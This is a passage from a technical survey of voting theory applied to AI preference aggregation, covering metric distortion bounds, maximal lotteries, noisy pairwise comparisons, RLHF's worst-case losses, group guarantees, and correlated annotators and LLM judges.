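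For more options, the 2015 paper that introduced metric distortion could guarantee only 5, using Copeland's rule. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah reached 3 in 2020. They look for an option x that lets us assign every person *v* a different partner *u*, such that *v* likes x at least as much as *u*'s favourite. (People can be their own partners.) For any other option y, the distance from *v* to x is then at most the distance from *v* to *u*'s favourite. That is no longer than the route from *v* to y, then to *u*, then to *u*'s favourite. The last leg is no longer than the distance from *u* to y, so

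distance(*v*, x) ≤ distance(*v*, y) + 2 × distance(*u*, y)

Adding this up over all the pairs shows that x costs at most three times as much as y.

The hard part was proving that such an option always exists. A later rule, Plurality Veto, finds one with a simple procedure. Each option starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has points, and the last option with points wins. Each person likes the winner at least as much as the option they take a point from, so we can pair them with the supporter who contributed that point.

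In the running example, Plurality Veto picks A. The worst-case ratio is 2.92 for A, 3.08 for B, and 2.00 for a lottery with a 52% chance of A. The metric distortion of every scoring rule grows without limit as options are added.

The bound of 3 can't be compared with the bound of order *m*², because the first is a ratio of costs and the second a ratio of utilities. If utility is 100 minus distance, costs of 1 and 3 correspond to utilities of 99 and 97. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, that the metric assumption is hard to justify in most settings. The assumption implies, for example, that each person's costs for two options differ by at most the distance between those options, and that distance is the same for everyone. Cai and colleagues reply that a rule with low distortion must do well in every space that fits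 the rankings, which suggests that it behaves sensibly even if no particular space is realistic. That is a reason to examine such a rule, but its guarantee still depends on the metric assumption.

### The race to 2.1248

Nobody yet knows the lowest metric distortion that a lottery can guarantee. Picking a random person's favourite gives just under 3. Researchers once conjectured that 2 was possible, but Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no rule can get below 2.11264. The best guarantee has moved quickly towards that limit:

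| | Guarantee | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu, 2024 | 2.753 | Maximal lotteries mixed with a variant of drawing a random person's favourite |
| Frank, and independently Ye, 2026 | 2.5 | Maximal lotteries mixed equally with a veto rule |
| Shah, 2026 | 2.1441 | Stable lotteries with a random number of draws |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | 2.1248 | A further generalisation of stable lotteries |

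The proof of the 2.5 bound is short. Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, runs the veto process continuously, with everyone removing points at the same time, then chooses an option by lottery with probabilities proportional to the options' average scores during the process. For any set S of options, let *q* be the share of people who rank something outside S above S's strongest member. Let *ℓ* be the chance that the lottery picks an option outside S that a randomly chosen person ranks below everything in S. By a theorem from the 2024 paper, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ if *ℓ* is at most λ*q* for every S.

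For the veto rule, *ℓ* is at most *q*². For maximal lotteries, it is at most the smaller of *q* and 1/2. Either rule alone gives λ = 1 and a distortion of 3. However, the veto rule's bound is weak only when *q* is close to 1, where the bound for maximal lotteries is strong. The average of the two bounds is never more than 3*q*/4, which gives λ = 3/4 and a distortion of 2.5.

The newer rules use a single game instead of a mixture. In the stable-lottery version of the game behind maximal lotteries, one player draws *k* options from a lottery, the other names a challenger, and a random person picks their favourite of the *k* + 1. The agent then draws once from the first player's equilibrium lottery. With *k* = 2, this guarantees 7/3. If a person prefers the challenger to a share *r* of the lottery, the challenger beats all *k* draws with probability *r*^*k*. Cai and colleagues replace *r*^*k*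 with other increasing functions of *r* and look for the best one. They show that no function of this kind gets below 2.1232, so closing the rest of the gap requires a different type of rule. The main ideas in their analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Shah also used GPT-5.6 Sol to obtain the proofs.

*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, November 2026) still listed 2.1248 as the best guarantee. Seddighin and Seddighin study simpler lotteries, which are easier to explain and audit. They prove that a lottery over two well-chosen options always achieves distortion below 3, though the improvement they can prove for every profile is extremely small. No rule that randomizes over only two options can guarantee better than 7/3.

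An unlucky draw can still be much worse than the average, but the loss is bounded for maximal lotteries. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that every option a maximal lottery can select has a total distance from the voters less than 8.124 times that of the best option.

### When the agent knows less than the full rankings

Developers of language models often know only what share of people prefer one response to another. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, study rules that use only these shares. The best such deterministic rule has a metric distortion between 3.1828 and 3.8284, and the best such lottery has a distortion of exactly 3, which maximal lotteries attain. If the agent also knows how often people pick each option as their favourite of three, a lottery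 can guarantee a distortion of 7/3. Asking people to pick the best of three responses would therefore improve the guarantee more than any number of further pairwise answers.

Some agents also have to decide before they have seen every option, as when a family is looking for a flat and any flat they turn down goes to somebody else. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies a deterministic agent that can keep its current choice or switch to each new arrival, but can never return to an option it has rejected. With unit-sum utilities, the distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of people times the number of options. With distances and three options, the best guarantee on distortion rises from 3 to √13, about 3.6.

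### Utilities built from known features

A bound that grows with the number of options is of little use for a language model, which has practically unlimited possible responses. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik avoid this by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Each person's weights and each option's features are non-negative and add up to 1. The options must also be varied enough that each person's weights match some mixture of the options' features.

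The best distortion for lotteries is then of order √*d*, however many options there are. With a million responses and ten features, the guarantee improves from 2√*m* = 2,000 to 2√*d*, or about 6.3. The rule modifies the Stable Lottery Rule in two ways. It uses committees of √*d* options, and when the coin lands tails, it uses a lottery whose average features are as evenly balanced as possible instead of picking any option at random. Adding copies of a response does not weaken the guarantee, because the copies add no information about anyone's weights.

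For deterministic rules, the best distortion is between order *d*² and order *d*³. The rule that attains *d*³ chooses one finalist for each feature, the option with the most of that feature, and then holds a plurality vote among the finalists. Everyone gives some feature a weight of at least 1/*d*, and that feature's finalist has at least 1/*d* of it, so each person's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/*d*² to them. The winner gets at least 1/*d* of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/*d*³.

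Ge and colleagues also calculated worst-case ratios for real profiles, using film ratings and opinions about abortion. The ratios fell as they added features, although the theoretical bounds rise with the number of features. These data are evidently unlike the profiles that produce the worst theoretical losses.

### Is the worst-case ratio the right standard?

A ratio can be large even when the loss is small. In the proof of the √*m* bound with 100 options, the best option gives an average utility of 0.109 and the lottery about 0.019. The ratio is 5.7, but the loss is 0.09 per person. Picking A in the running example has a ratio of at most 1.96 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the loss can be as high as 0.49 per person. An agent that makes many decisions should usually care more about the second case, because losses, unlike ratios, add up across decisions.

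This is the argument for regret, which is the best option's welfare minus the welfare of the agent's choice. Adding a constant to somebody's utilities changes a ratio but not regret. Regret still depends on the unit used for each person's utilities and on the least favourable utilities. In the running example, the worst regret on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.49 per person for A and 0.02 for B. When each person's utilities add up to 1 instead, it is 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B, so the option with the lower worst regret again changes with the scale.

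Gonczarowski and colleagues consider the worst case too conservative to identify good rules, and the results for plurality and Borda support this view. They instead assume that every utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, and calculate the expected ratio given the rankings. With two options, majority rule is best whatever the distribution. With more than two options, the scoring rule that maximises expected welfare also comes very close to the best expected ratio if there are enough people or enough options, so an agent rarely has to choose between the two goals.

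That scoring rule depends on the distribution, which the agent may not know. Binomial voting is designed for this case. An option in position *k* out of *m* gets points in proportion to the chance of at least *k* heads in *m* coin tosses, which is also the chance that the *k*th highest of *m* random utilities is above the median. With three options, the points are 7/8, 4/8 and 1/8, which are equally spaced, so the rule is equivalent to the Borda count and picks B in the running example. With four options, second place is worth 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 under Borda.

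If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is *ν*, binomial voting achieves at least *ν*/2 of the highest possible expected welfare. That bound is only a quarter when the median is 0.5, and close to zero when most options are nearly worthless to most people. The guarantee also requires people's utilities to be independent.

Worst-case analysis is still useful when the agent knows nothing about the distribution of utilities, or when even a small chance of a terrible result would be unacceptable. It also led to stable lotteries, which protect large groups that other rules might ignore. But an agent with even rough knowledge of people's utilities shouldn't choose based on a small difference in worst-case ratios. When each person's utilities add up to 1, A's worst ratio of 3.88 is about 6% lower than B's 4.12. If all such utilities are equally likely, B's expected total is 44.1 and A's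 is 36.6, so an agent that picked A for its slightly better worst case would lose about a sixth of the expected welfare.

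## How much is lost when choices are noisy

The distortion bounds in the last section assume that people rank options without mistakes. When people make mistakes, an agent can learn more from their rankings, because people make more mistakes when they care less about the choice.

In the running example, where 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, A beats B even if B would bring almost twice as much welfare. Suppose that each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 and that their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. If the majority value B at 0.9, they pick B over A more than a third of the time, and B wins 68% of all comparisons. If they value B at 0.02, they hardly ever pick it, and A wins 51%. An agent that picks whichever option wins more comparisons gets the better one in both cases. It picks the worse option only if the majority value B at between 0.04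 and 0.28. If everyone in the majority values B equally, the agent's worst-case ratio is 1.24, compared with 1.96 when nobody makes mistakes.

### One noisy answer per person

Gölz and colleagues work out how much this helps in general. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 but don't have to add up to 1 or cover the whole range. The agent receives one pairwise comparison from each of an unlimited number of people, whose utilities can differ in any way. Each person's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and a β that everyone shares.

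Utilities differ by at most 1, so β determines how often people pick the best possible option over a worthless one. They do so 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues suggest a mistake rate of 1% as an illustration, which gives a β of about 4.6.

Using the same β for everyone replaces the normalisation that the error-free bounds needed. It puts everyone's utilities on one scale by treating two people who answer a question equally reliably as having equally large utility gaps. The guarantee depends on this interpersonal comparison.

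### Trapping the curve between two lines

The proof of the main bound is short. Let *d* be a person's utility for x minus their utility for y. They pick x with probability σ(β*d*), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. As a function of *d*, this probability has slope β/4 at *d* = 0 and flattens as *d* moves away from 0 in either direction. Let *s* = σ(β) − 1/2, which is the slope of the straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at *d* = 1.

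If *d* is positive, the curve lies below its tangent, so it is at most (β/4)*d*. If *d* is negative, the curve lies below the straight line from *d* = −1 to *d* = 0, so it is at most *sd*. Since β/4 is at least as large as *s*, and utilities are never negative, both cases give

chance of picking x − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × *u*(x) − *s* × *u*(y)

The right side is linear in the utilities, so we can average over the whole population. The chance becomes the win rate of x over y, and the utilities become average utilities, however much people disagree.

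Now draw x from a maximal lottery and let y be the best option. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons against any option, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

welfare of the best option / welfare of the lottery ≤ (β/4)/*s* = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

| β | Slope at zero (β/4) | Slope of the straight line (*s*) | Bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.231 | 1.08 |
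| 2 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.493 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.500 | 5.00 |

The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. With noisy answers and β = 5, a maximal lottery never loses more than a factor of 2.53, whereas with error-free rankings of a million options, even the best lottery can lose a factor of more than 500.

More noise gives a better guarantee, because people's choices then fall on a straighter part of the curve, but the agent needs more answers to measure the win rates. If the options range from excellent to dreadful, people may almost never pick the worst over the best, which weakens the guarantee. If they did so only once in a million times, β would be about 13.8 and the bound 6.9.

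### Plans that can go wrong

The proof uses only the fact that the lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best alternative. Gölz and colleagues note that it therefore still works when the agent can choose only from a restricted set of lotteries, provided the set is closed and contains every mixture of its members. A plan with uncertain results is a lottery, so an agent that can choose at random between its plans has the same guarantee, measured against the best plan available. People only need to compare the outcomes.

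This is one of the few guarantees for an agent that has to weigh risks without knowing anyone's utilities, but it is loose. Suppose a large group of people all share Tom's utilities for the three hotels (1, 0.7 and 0), and waiting again gives a 60% chance of the best hotel and otherwise the bad one. At β = 5, the decent hotel wins 18.2% of comparisons with the best hotel and 97.1% with the bad one. Its win rate against waiting is therefore 0.6 × 18.2% + 0.4 × 97.1% = 49.8%. Because this is below 50%, the agent waits, which gives an expected utility of 0.6 instead of the decent hotel's 0.7.

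That loss is well within the guarantee, but an ordinary reward model would have avoided it. When everyone has the same utilities, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers them, and the agent books the decent hotel. Maximal lotteries protect against the worst kinds of disagreement, but an agent that uses them may do worse when people agree.

### Why no rule can promise more

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller factor if each person gives only one comparison and there are many options. The population used earlier to show why pooling fails is close to the worst case once we add more options like y. A tenth of the people get 1 from x and 0 from everything else, while the rest get 0 from x and 0.044 from each other option. At β = 5, the population splits evenly on every pair, so the answers can't be used to identify x, even though its average utility is 0.1 and that of every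 other option is about 0.04. An agent that picks at random among ten options gets, on average, less than half the available welfare. As the number of options grows, the ratio of the available welfare to the agent's average approaches 2.52, or 2.53 if the minority is also very small.

If each person answers several questions, an agent might identify x from the pattern of each person's answers. But the bound still applies to any rule that chooses a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other by majority, with probability at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of options. If x is very slightly less popular than in the example, it loses every majority contest but is still worth about two and a half times as much as any other option. To get a better guarantee, an agent must sometimes choose a Condorcet loser with probability above 1/*m*, which most voting theorists would regard as a serious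 defect.

### Which rules benefit from the noise

Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible factor, but many agents need a simpler rule or one that doesn't randomise. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) assume that people's full rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each pair of options follows the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the Borda count and Copeland's rule have at most twice the factor of maximal lotteries, so at most 5.07 at β = 5. For Borda, this improves on a bound from Gölz and colleagues, which was the square of the factor for maximal lotteries.

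The argument for Copeland's rule extends the previous proof. Let *D* be the factor for maximal lotteries. Suppose the Copeland winner, w, doesn't beat the best option, b. Then some third option, y, beats b and loses to w. Because w beats y, w has at least 1/*D* of the welfare of y, by the previous proof.

We can get another bound by comparing w and b with an imaginary option that is worthless to everyone. Against y, w's win rate exceeds the worthless option's by at most β/4 times w's welfare, while b's exceeds it by at least *s* times the difference in welfare between b and y. Since w does at least as well against y as b does, w's welfare is at least 1/*D* of that difference. Either y's welfare or the difference is at least half of b's welfare, so w's welfare is at least 1/(2*D*) of b's.

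When β is large, both rules can lose a factor of nearly β, so they can be about twice as bad as maximal lotteries.

| Rule | Distortion with error-free rankings, utilities adding up to 1 | Distortion with noisy choices, utilities between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | Infinite | *D*, or about β/2 for large β |
| Borda and Copeland | Infinite | At most 2*D* |
| Plurality | Order *m*² | At least about e^β/2 − 1 or *m*/2 − 1, whichever is smaller |
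| Pruned Plurality Veto | Order *m*² | At least (β ln *m*)/6 for a wide range of β |
| A random person's favourite | Order *m*^(3/2) | Nearly *m* when there is little noise |

(Pruned Plurality Veto drops options with very few first places before running Plurality Veto.)

Noise almost reverses the earlier ordering of the rules. In the profile that gave Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries an infinite distortion, everyone ranked z second although it was worth nothing to anyone. This required each person to rank z above two other worthless options every time. With noise, people would order worthless options at random. Each person's favourite would then beat z, and none of the three rules would choose z.

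Plurality doesn't benefit in the same way, because similar options still split the vote when choices are noisy. Suppose there are 1,000 options and β = 5. For 99.2% of people, each of 999 similar options has a utility of 1 and the remaining option, w, has a utility of 0. For the other 0.8%, w has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Each of the similar options gets about 0.100% of first places and w gets 0.104%, so w wins even though its average utility is 0.008 and each of the others' is 0.992, or 124 times as much.

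Part of the loss under Borda and Copeland comes from not randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, every deterministic rule that uses only majority margins rounded to a fixed precision can lose a factor of about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries. Three options can form a symmetrical cycle in which any of them might be the bad one, so a rule that always picks the same option may pick the bad one. Nobody yet knows the best factor for deterministic rules in general.

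Alipour and Goyal also point out an awkward mismatch between distortion, which is a ratio of utilities, and people's comparisons, which depend on the difference. If everyone gets 0.02 from x and 0.0002 from y, x is 100 times as good, but at β = 5 it wins only 52.5% of comparisons. An agent with a small sample could easily choose y, and the distortion would be huge even though hardly anyone would mind.

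### Does RLHF lose exponentially much?

An unrestricted reward model ranks options by Borda score, but RLHF also keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy, so these bounds don't settle how well RLHF does. Gölz and colleagues model this closeness as a limit on the KL divergence between the two policies, and compare the resulting policy with the best one within the limit. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the factor *D*, because the policies within the limit form the kind of set that the proof covers. RLHF can do far worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in β.

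Here is a numerical version of their construction, with β = 10. Of every 10,000 people, 9,998 get a utility of 1 from response c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. The other two people get 1 from b and 0 from both a and c.

| | Average utility | Wins against c | Share of the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.022% | Half |
| b | 0.0002 | 0.025% | Half |
| c | 0.9998 | | Almost none |

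Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of its two devoted supporters, so it gets a slightly higher reward. If people compared a and b directly, a would win 73% of the time, but the data contain too few of those comparisons to affect the fit. The reference policy hardly ever produces c, and the KL limit keeps training from making c common. Training can only shift probability between a and b, so RLHF shifts it to b. The best policy would produce a, which is worth 500 times as much as b.

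In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the data and those of the reference policy. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before the policy is trained. Let *B* be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty, the distortion is of order β*B*, up to logarithmic factors. If the data come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

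The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Both assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and don't clip the rewards, while Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when there is no mismatch. The bound of order β from Oko and colleagues also requires that β is at least 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the developer draws pairs of responses independently from the reference policy.

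The loss in the example reaches the full factor of 500 only if the mismatch is enormous, and the reference policy must produce c with a probability of around one in 10^1000. At one in 10^100, training raises the probability of c a little and leaves some probability on a, and the loss falls to a factor of about 11. This supports the conclusion of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. Developers can also avoid most of the problem by collecting comparisons between the current model's own responses instead of reusing comparisons between other models' responses.

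They also need to draw the two responses in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some responses tend to appear together, RLHF's loss can be unlimited at any β. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its top model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. This is a worst case, and they don't show that it has happened.

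### A guarantee for every group

A policy can have high average welfare and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a chatbot that knows which groups each user belongs to and can give different users different lotteries over responses. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can find a maximal lottery for each. Overlapping groups are harder, because someone who belongs to three of them still gets only one response. With ten groups, finding a separate lottery for every combination would require up to 1,024 lotteries, and there would be little data for most of them.

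The algorithm keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted blend of the lotteries for that user's groups. After each comparison, it shifts those lotteries towards the responses that do well and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries outperform the blend. With enough data, no single lottery wins more than about half its comparisons against the resulting policy within any group. The linear bound then gives every group the same guarantee that the whole population had. At β = 5, each group gets at least 1/2.53 of the welfare it would get from its best single lottery.

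The guarantee improves when the members of a group agree. If we apply the same inequality to how far each option falls short of a person's favourite, instead of to its utility, the lost welfare is at most *D* − 1 times the average shortfall under the group's best lottery. If that average is 0.05, the group loses at most 0.08 at β = 5. If everyone shares a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the group loses nothing. The same bound holds for a whole population treated as one group, so maximal lotteries lose little when people largely agree on what is best.

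Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured welfare using other people's ratings. A limit on KL divergence kept every lottery fairly close to an even chance of each coffee.

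| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Even chance of each coffee, with no training | 1.12 |
| The same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than a randomly picked coffee would have. The groupwise method did better for all six groups. However, the researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the data, and they deliberately included some whose preferences differed from the average, which gives a groupwise method more room to help.

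These simulated answers followed the ratings without mistakes, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The low distortions therefore came from the data, in which people's preferences were evidently far from the worst case. With noisy answers at β = 4, distortion was 1.09 for the groupwise method and 1.27 for Nash learning, while the theoretical bound without a groupwise refinement is 2.07.

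### When the noise model is wrong

The two-line argument works for any noise formula whose curve is symmetrical, steepest at zero and flatter as the gap grows. The factor is always the slope at zero divided by the slope of the straight line. With Thurstone's normally distributed errors and a 1% mistake rate between the best and worst possible options, the factor is 1.89, compared with 2.34 under Bradley–Terry.

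The guarantee requires people's choices to be noisy when they care little about the difference. If annotators always pick the response without a typo, although they hardly mind typos, the curve is almost vertical at zero and the factor has no useful upper bound. Brodkey and colleagues' result about win rates within each group would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how utilities lead to choices, but a high win rate would no longer be strong evidence of high welfare.

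Cleaning up the data can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer asks each person the same question three times, gets independent answers and keeps only the majority answer. At β = 5, this makes the curve 1.5 times as steep at zero but hardly changes its height at the far end, so the worst-case factor rises from 2.53 to 3.75.

The assumption that everyone shares the same β is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose half the people get a utility of 0.05 from x and 0 from y, but are decisive, with a β of 50, and pick x 92% of the time. The other half get 1 from y and 0 from x, but are hesitant, with a β of 2, and pick y 88% of the time. Then x wins 52% of comparisons, although y brings 20 times as much welfare. An agent that assumed a β of 2 for everyone would have expected y to bring at most 1.31 times as much welfare as x. Asking people repeatedly would show that some are more consistent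 than others, but not whether the consistent ones care more.

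## Principals whose reports are correlated

Most of the rules so far give every report equal weight, however alike the people behind the reports are. Suppose 60 of 100 people tell an agent that they prefer restaurant X to restaurant Y for a dinner. They may all have read the same review, which says that Y's kitchen is dirty, they may all be vegetarians and Y a steakhouse, or one person may have sent all 60 messages.

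The reports are statistically correlated in each case, but the agent should treat the cases differently. If the 60 people rely on one review, the agent has roughly one piece of evidence about Y's kitchen, so it should discount their reports. If they are vegetarians, it shouldn't discount them, because 60 people would go hungry at Y. If one person sent all the messages, the agent should count them as one report.

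The agent has to know whether people are reporting what they want or what they believe, and the choice of voting rule doesn't settle this. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises total utility under some assignment of utilities to votes if and only if it picks the option most likely to be correct under some model of voters' mistakes. Conitzer (2013), in *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*, notes that many votes reflect both what people want and what they believe.

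### Shared errors and the jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why many reports can be better evidence than one. Suppose one of two options is correct, and an odd number of voters each independently pick it with the same probability, above one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

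Independence is the weak point. If each report has variance *s*² and every pair of reports has correlation ρ, the average of *n* reports has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent reports would give *s*²/*n*, so the group is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people count as about 9 and 1,000 people as 9.9, and no group can count as more than 10. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 called the factor by which the variance grows the design effect.

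The effective number describes how much the group's average varies, not how often its majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large majority is wrong exactly as often as shared circumstances push each person's accuracy below one half. Two groups can therefore have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation, but very different majorities:

| | Group with difficult questions | Group with misleading questions |
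|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are difficult or misleading | 79% | 37.5% |
| Each person's accuracy on those questions | 52% | 40% |
| Each person's accuracy on the rest | 90% | 72% |
| Each person's accuracy overall | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between two people's errors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | 100% | 62.5% |

In the group with difficult questions, correlation only slows the majority's progress towards the truth. In the other group, even a million people are barely more reliable than one.

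### When large correlated groups still decide well

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) gives general conditions under which a large group of people finds the right answer even when their votes are correlated. Each person's vote can be wrong but must point to the right answer on average. As the population grows, the average variance of the votes must grow more slowly than the population, and the average covariance between different people's errors must shrink towards zero. The result covers any suitable rule whose outcome depends on the average of the votes, including majority rule, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule.

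The covariance is between people's errors, not their votes. Two people who are always right always vote the same way, but their errors have zero covariance because they make none. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the group with difficult questions violates the last one and still succeeds.

The last condition distinguishes local influence from reliance on a common source. Suppose each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of 20 friends and none with anyone else's. The design effect is 11 however large the population is, so 1,000 people count as about 91 independent people, and 100,000 as about 9,100. But if everyone relies on the same few newspapers, the average covariance doesn't shrink as the population grows, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that the group can't be more reliable than those sources. Pivato adds that errors in opposite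 directions help because they cancel, which is an argument for exposing people to opposing views.

### Weighting reports by their correlations

If the agent knows the correlations, it can get a more accurate estimate than a simple average gives. For unbiased estimates whose errors have covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate weighted average uses weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, the inverse of the matrix times a column of ones.

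*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) describes a group of 24 in which 20 members are strongly correlated and four are independent. Suppose every member's error has a variance of 1 and the 20 have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Together, the 20 reports are as informative as 1.1 independent ones. A simple average gives them 83% of the weight and has an error variance of 0.64. The weights that minimize the variance give the 20 a combined 22% and each of the other four about 20%, which reduces the variance to 0.20.

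These weights can be negative. Suppose Tom's estimate has an error variance of 1, Nell's has 4, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The best combination is 4/3 of Tom's estimate minus 1/3 of Nell's, because subtracting some of Nell's estimate cancels part of the error they share. These weights make sense if the agent wants to know how far away a hotel is. If Tom and Nell were reporting how much they would enjoy the hotel, the same weights would lead the agent to choose hotels partly because Nell dislikes them.

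The agent also needs good evidence about the correlations, because a group of 24 has 276 pairs, and errors in estimating their correlations carry over to the weights. The agent can't defend a rule just by pointing out that votes may depend on each other. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) shows that, without restrictions on that dependence, every voting rule is the best estimator under some model of voters' mistakes.

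### Voters on social networks

Conitzer first describes a model in which the agent should ignore who knows whom, even though people who talk to each other may share errors. In this model, neighbours influence each other's votes, but the strength of that influence doesn't depend on which option is correct. The influence therefore changes the probability of any given set of votes by the same factor under both answers, so it cancels out when the agent compares them.

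In Conitzer's other model, each pair of neighbours has one conversation, which favours the correct option with a probability *p* above one half, independently of the other conversations. Each person votes with the majority of their own conversations. The network now matters, as Conitzer shows with an example of 16 people who have three neighbours each. Eight of them form two tight groups of four and all vote for one option. The other eight form a ring, with each person also linked to the one opposite, and all vote for the other option. The tight groups are slightly more likely to be right if *p* is 0.6, but the ring is more likely to be right if *p* is 0.9, because there are more ways for a few misleading conversations to produce the tight groups' votes than the ring's. Therefore, no measure of a person's position in the network can determine how much their vote should count.

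An agent rarely knows the social network connecting its principals. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015) look for voting rules that find the true ranking of several options when the population is large, whatever its network. In their model, conversations give noisy estimates of each option's quality, and each person ranks the options by a weighted average of the estimates they heard. If the noise is the same for every option and nobody relies too heavily on a few conversations, the Borda count finds the true ranking. So does any rule that agrees with the majority on every pair of options whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

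If some options are harder to judge than others, the Borda count can fail while the majority rules still work. Suppose options a, b and c have true qualities of 1.1, 1 and 0, and the standard deviation of people's estimates is 3 for a and 0.1 for b and c. Then a beats b in 51% of rankings and c in 64%, while b beats c almost every time. The Borda count picks b, although a is better. The running example, where 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, has a similar pattern. If people disagreed about A only because its quality was hard to judge, that would be a reason to choose A, but the reason doesn't apply if they have different tastes.

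The positive results hold only when information comes from many independent conversations. If everyone copies one central person's initial opinion, all the votes agree, and no rule based only on the votes can correct that person's mistake. If the central person has listened to everyone else, an agent that knows the network can do better by following that person's final vote.

### How correlated are real annotators?

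The clearest recent measurements concern AI models that stand in for human annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main data set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For human annotators, Kohli's effective number of independent judges ranges from 4.0 to 5.8 across three data sets, which suggests that people share errors too, but less than the models do.

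The effective number of reports depends on what the agent uses them to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as about two judges when the goal was to match the majority label. When the goal was to reproduce the spread of human answers, the models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers per item.

Another problem is that one person's answers resemble each other. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the same outputs of several AI systems. Differences between the raters explained 22% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.7% for differences between the systems. Removing any one rater could change which system came first. Reaching a conventional standard of reliability would take 27 raters, and three raters could not reach it however many more sentences they rated.

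An annotator who gives many answers is a mild case of one person speaking through several reports. A developer can keep prolific annotators from dominating by averaging each annotator's answers before averaging across annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does this, and the correction changed its results by less than one point. An AI model that answers repeatedly is a more extreme case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

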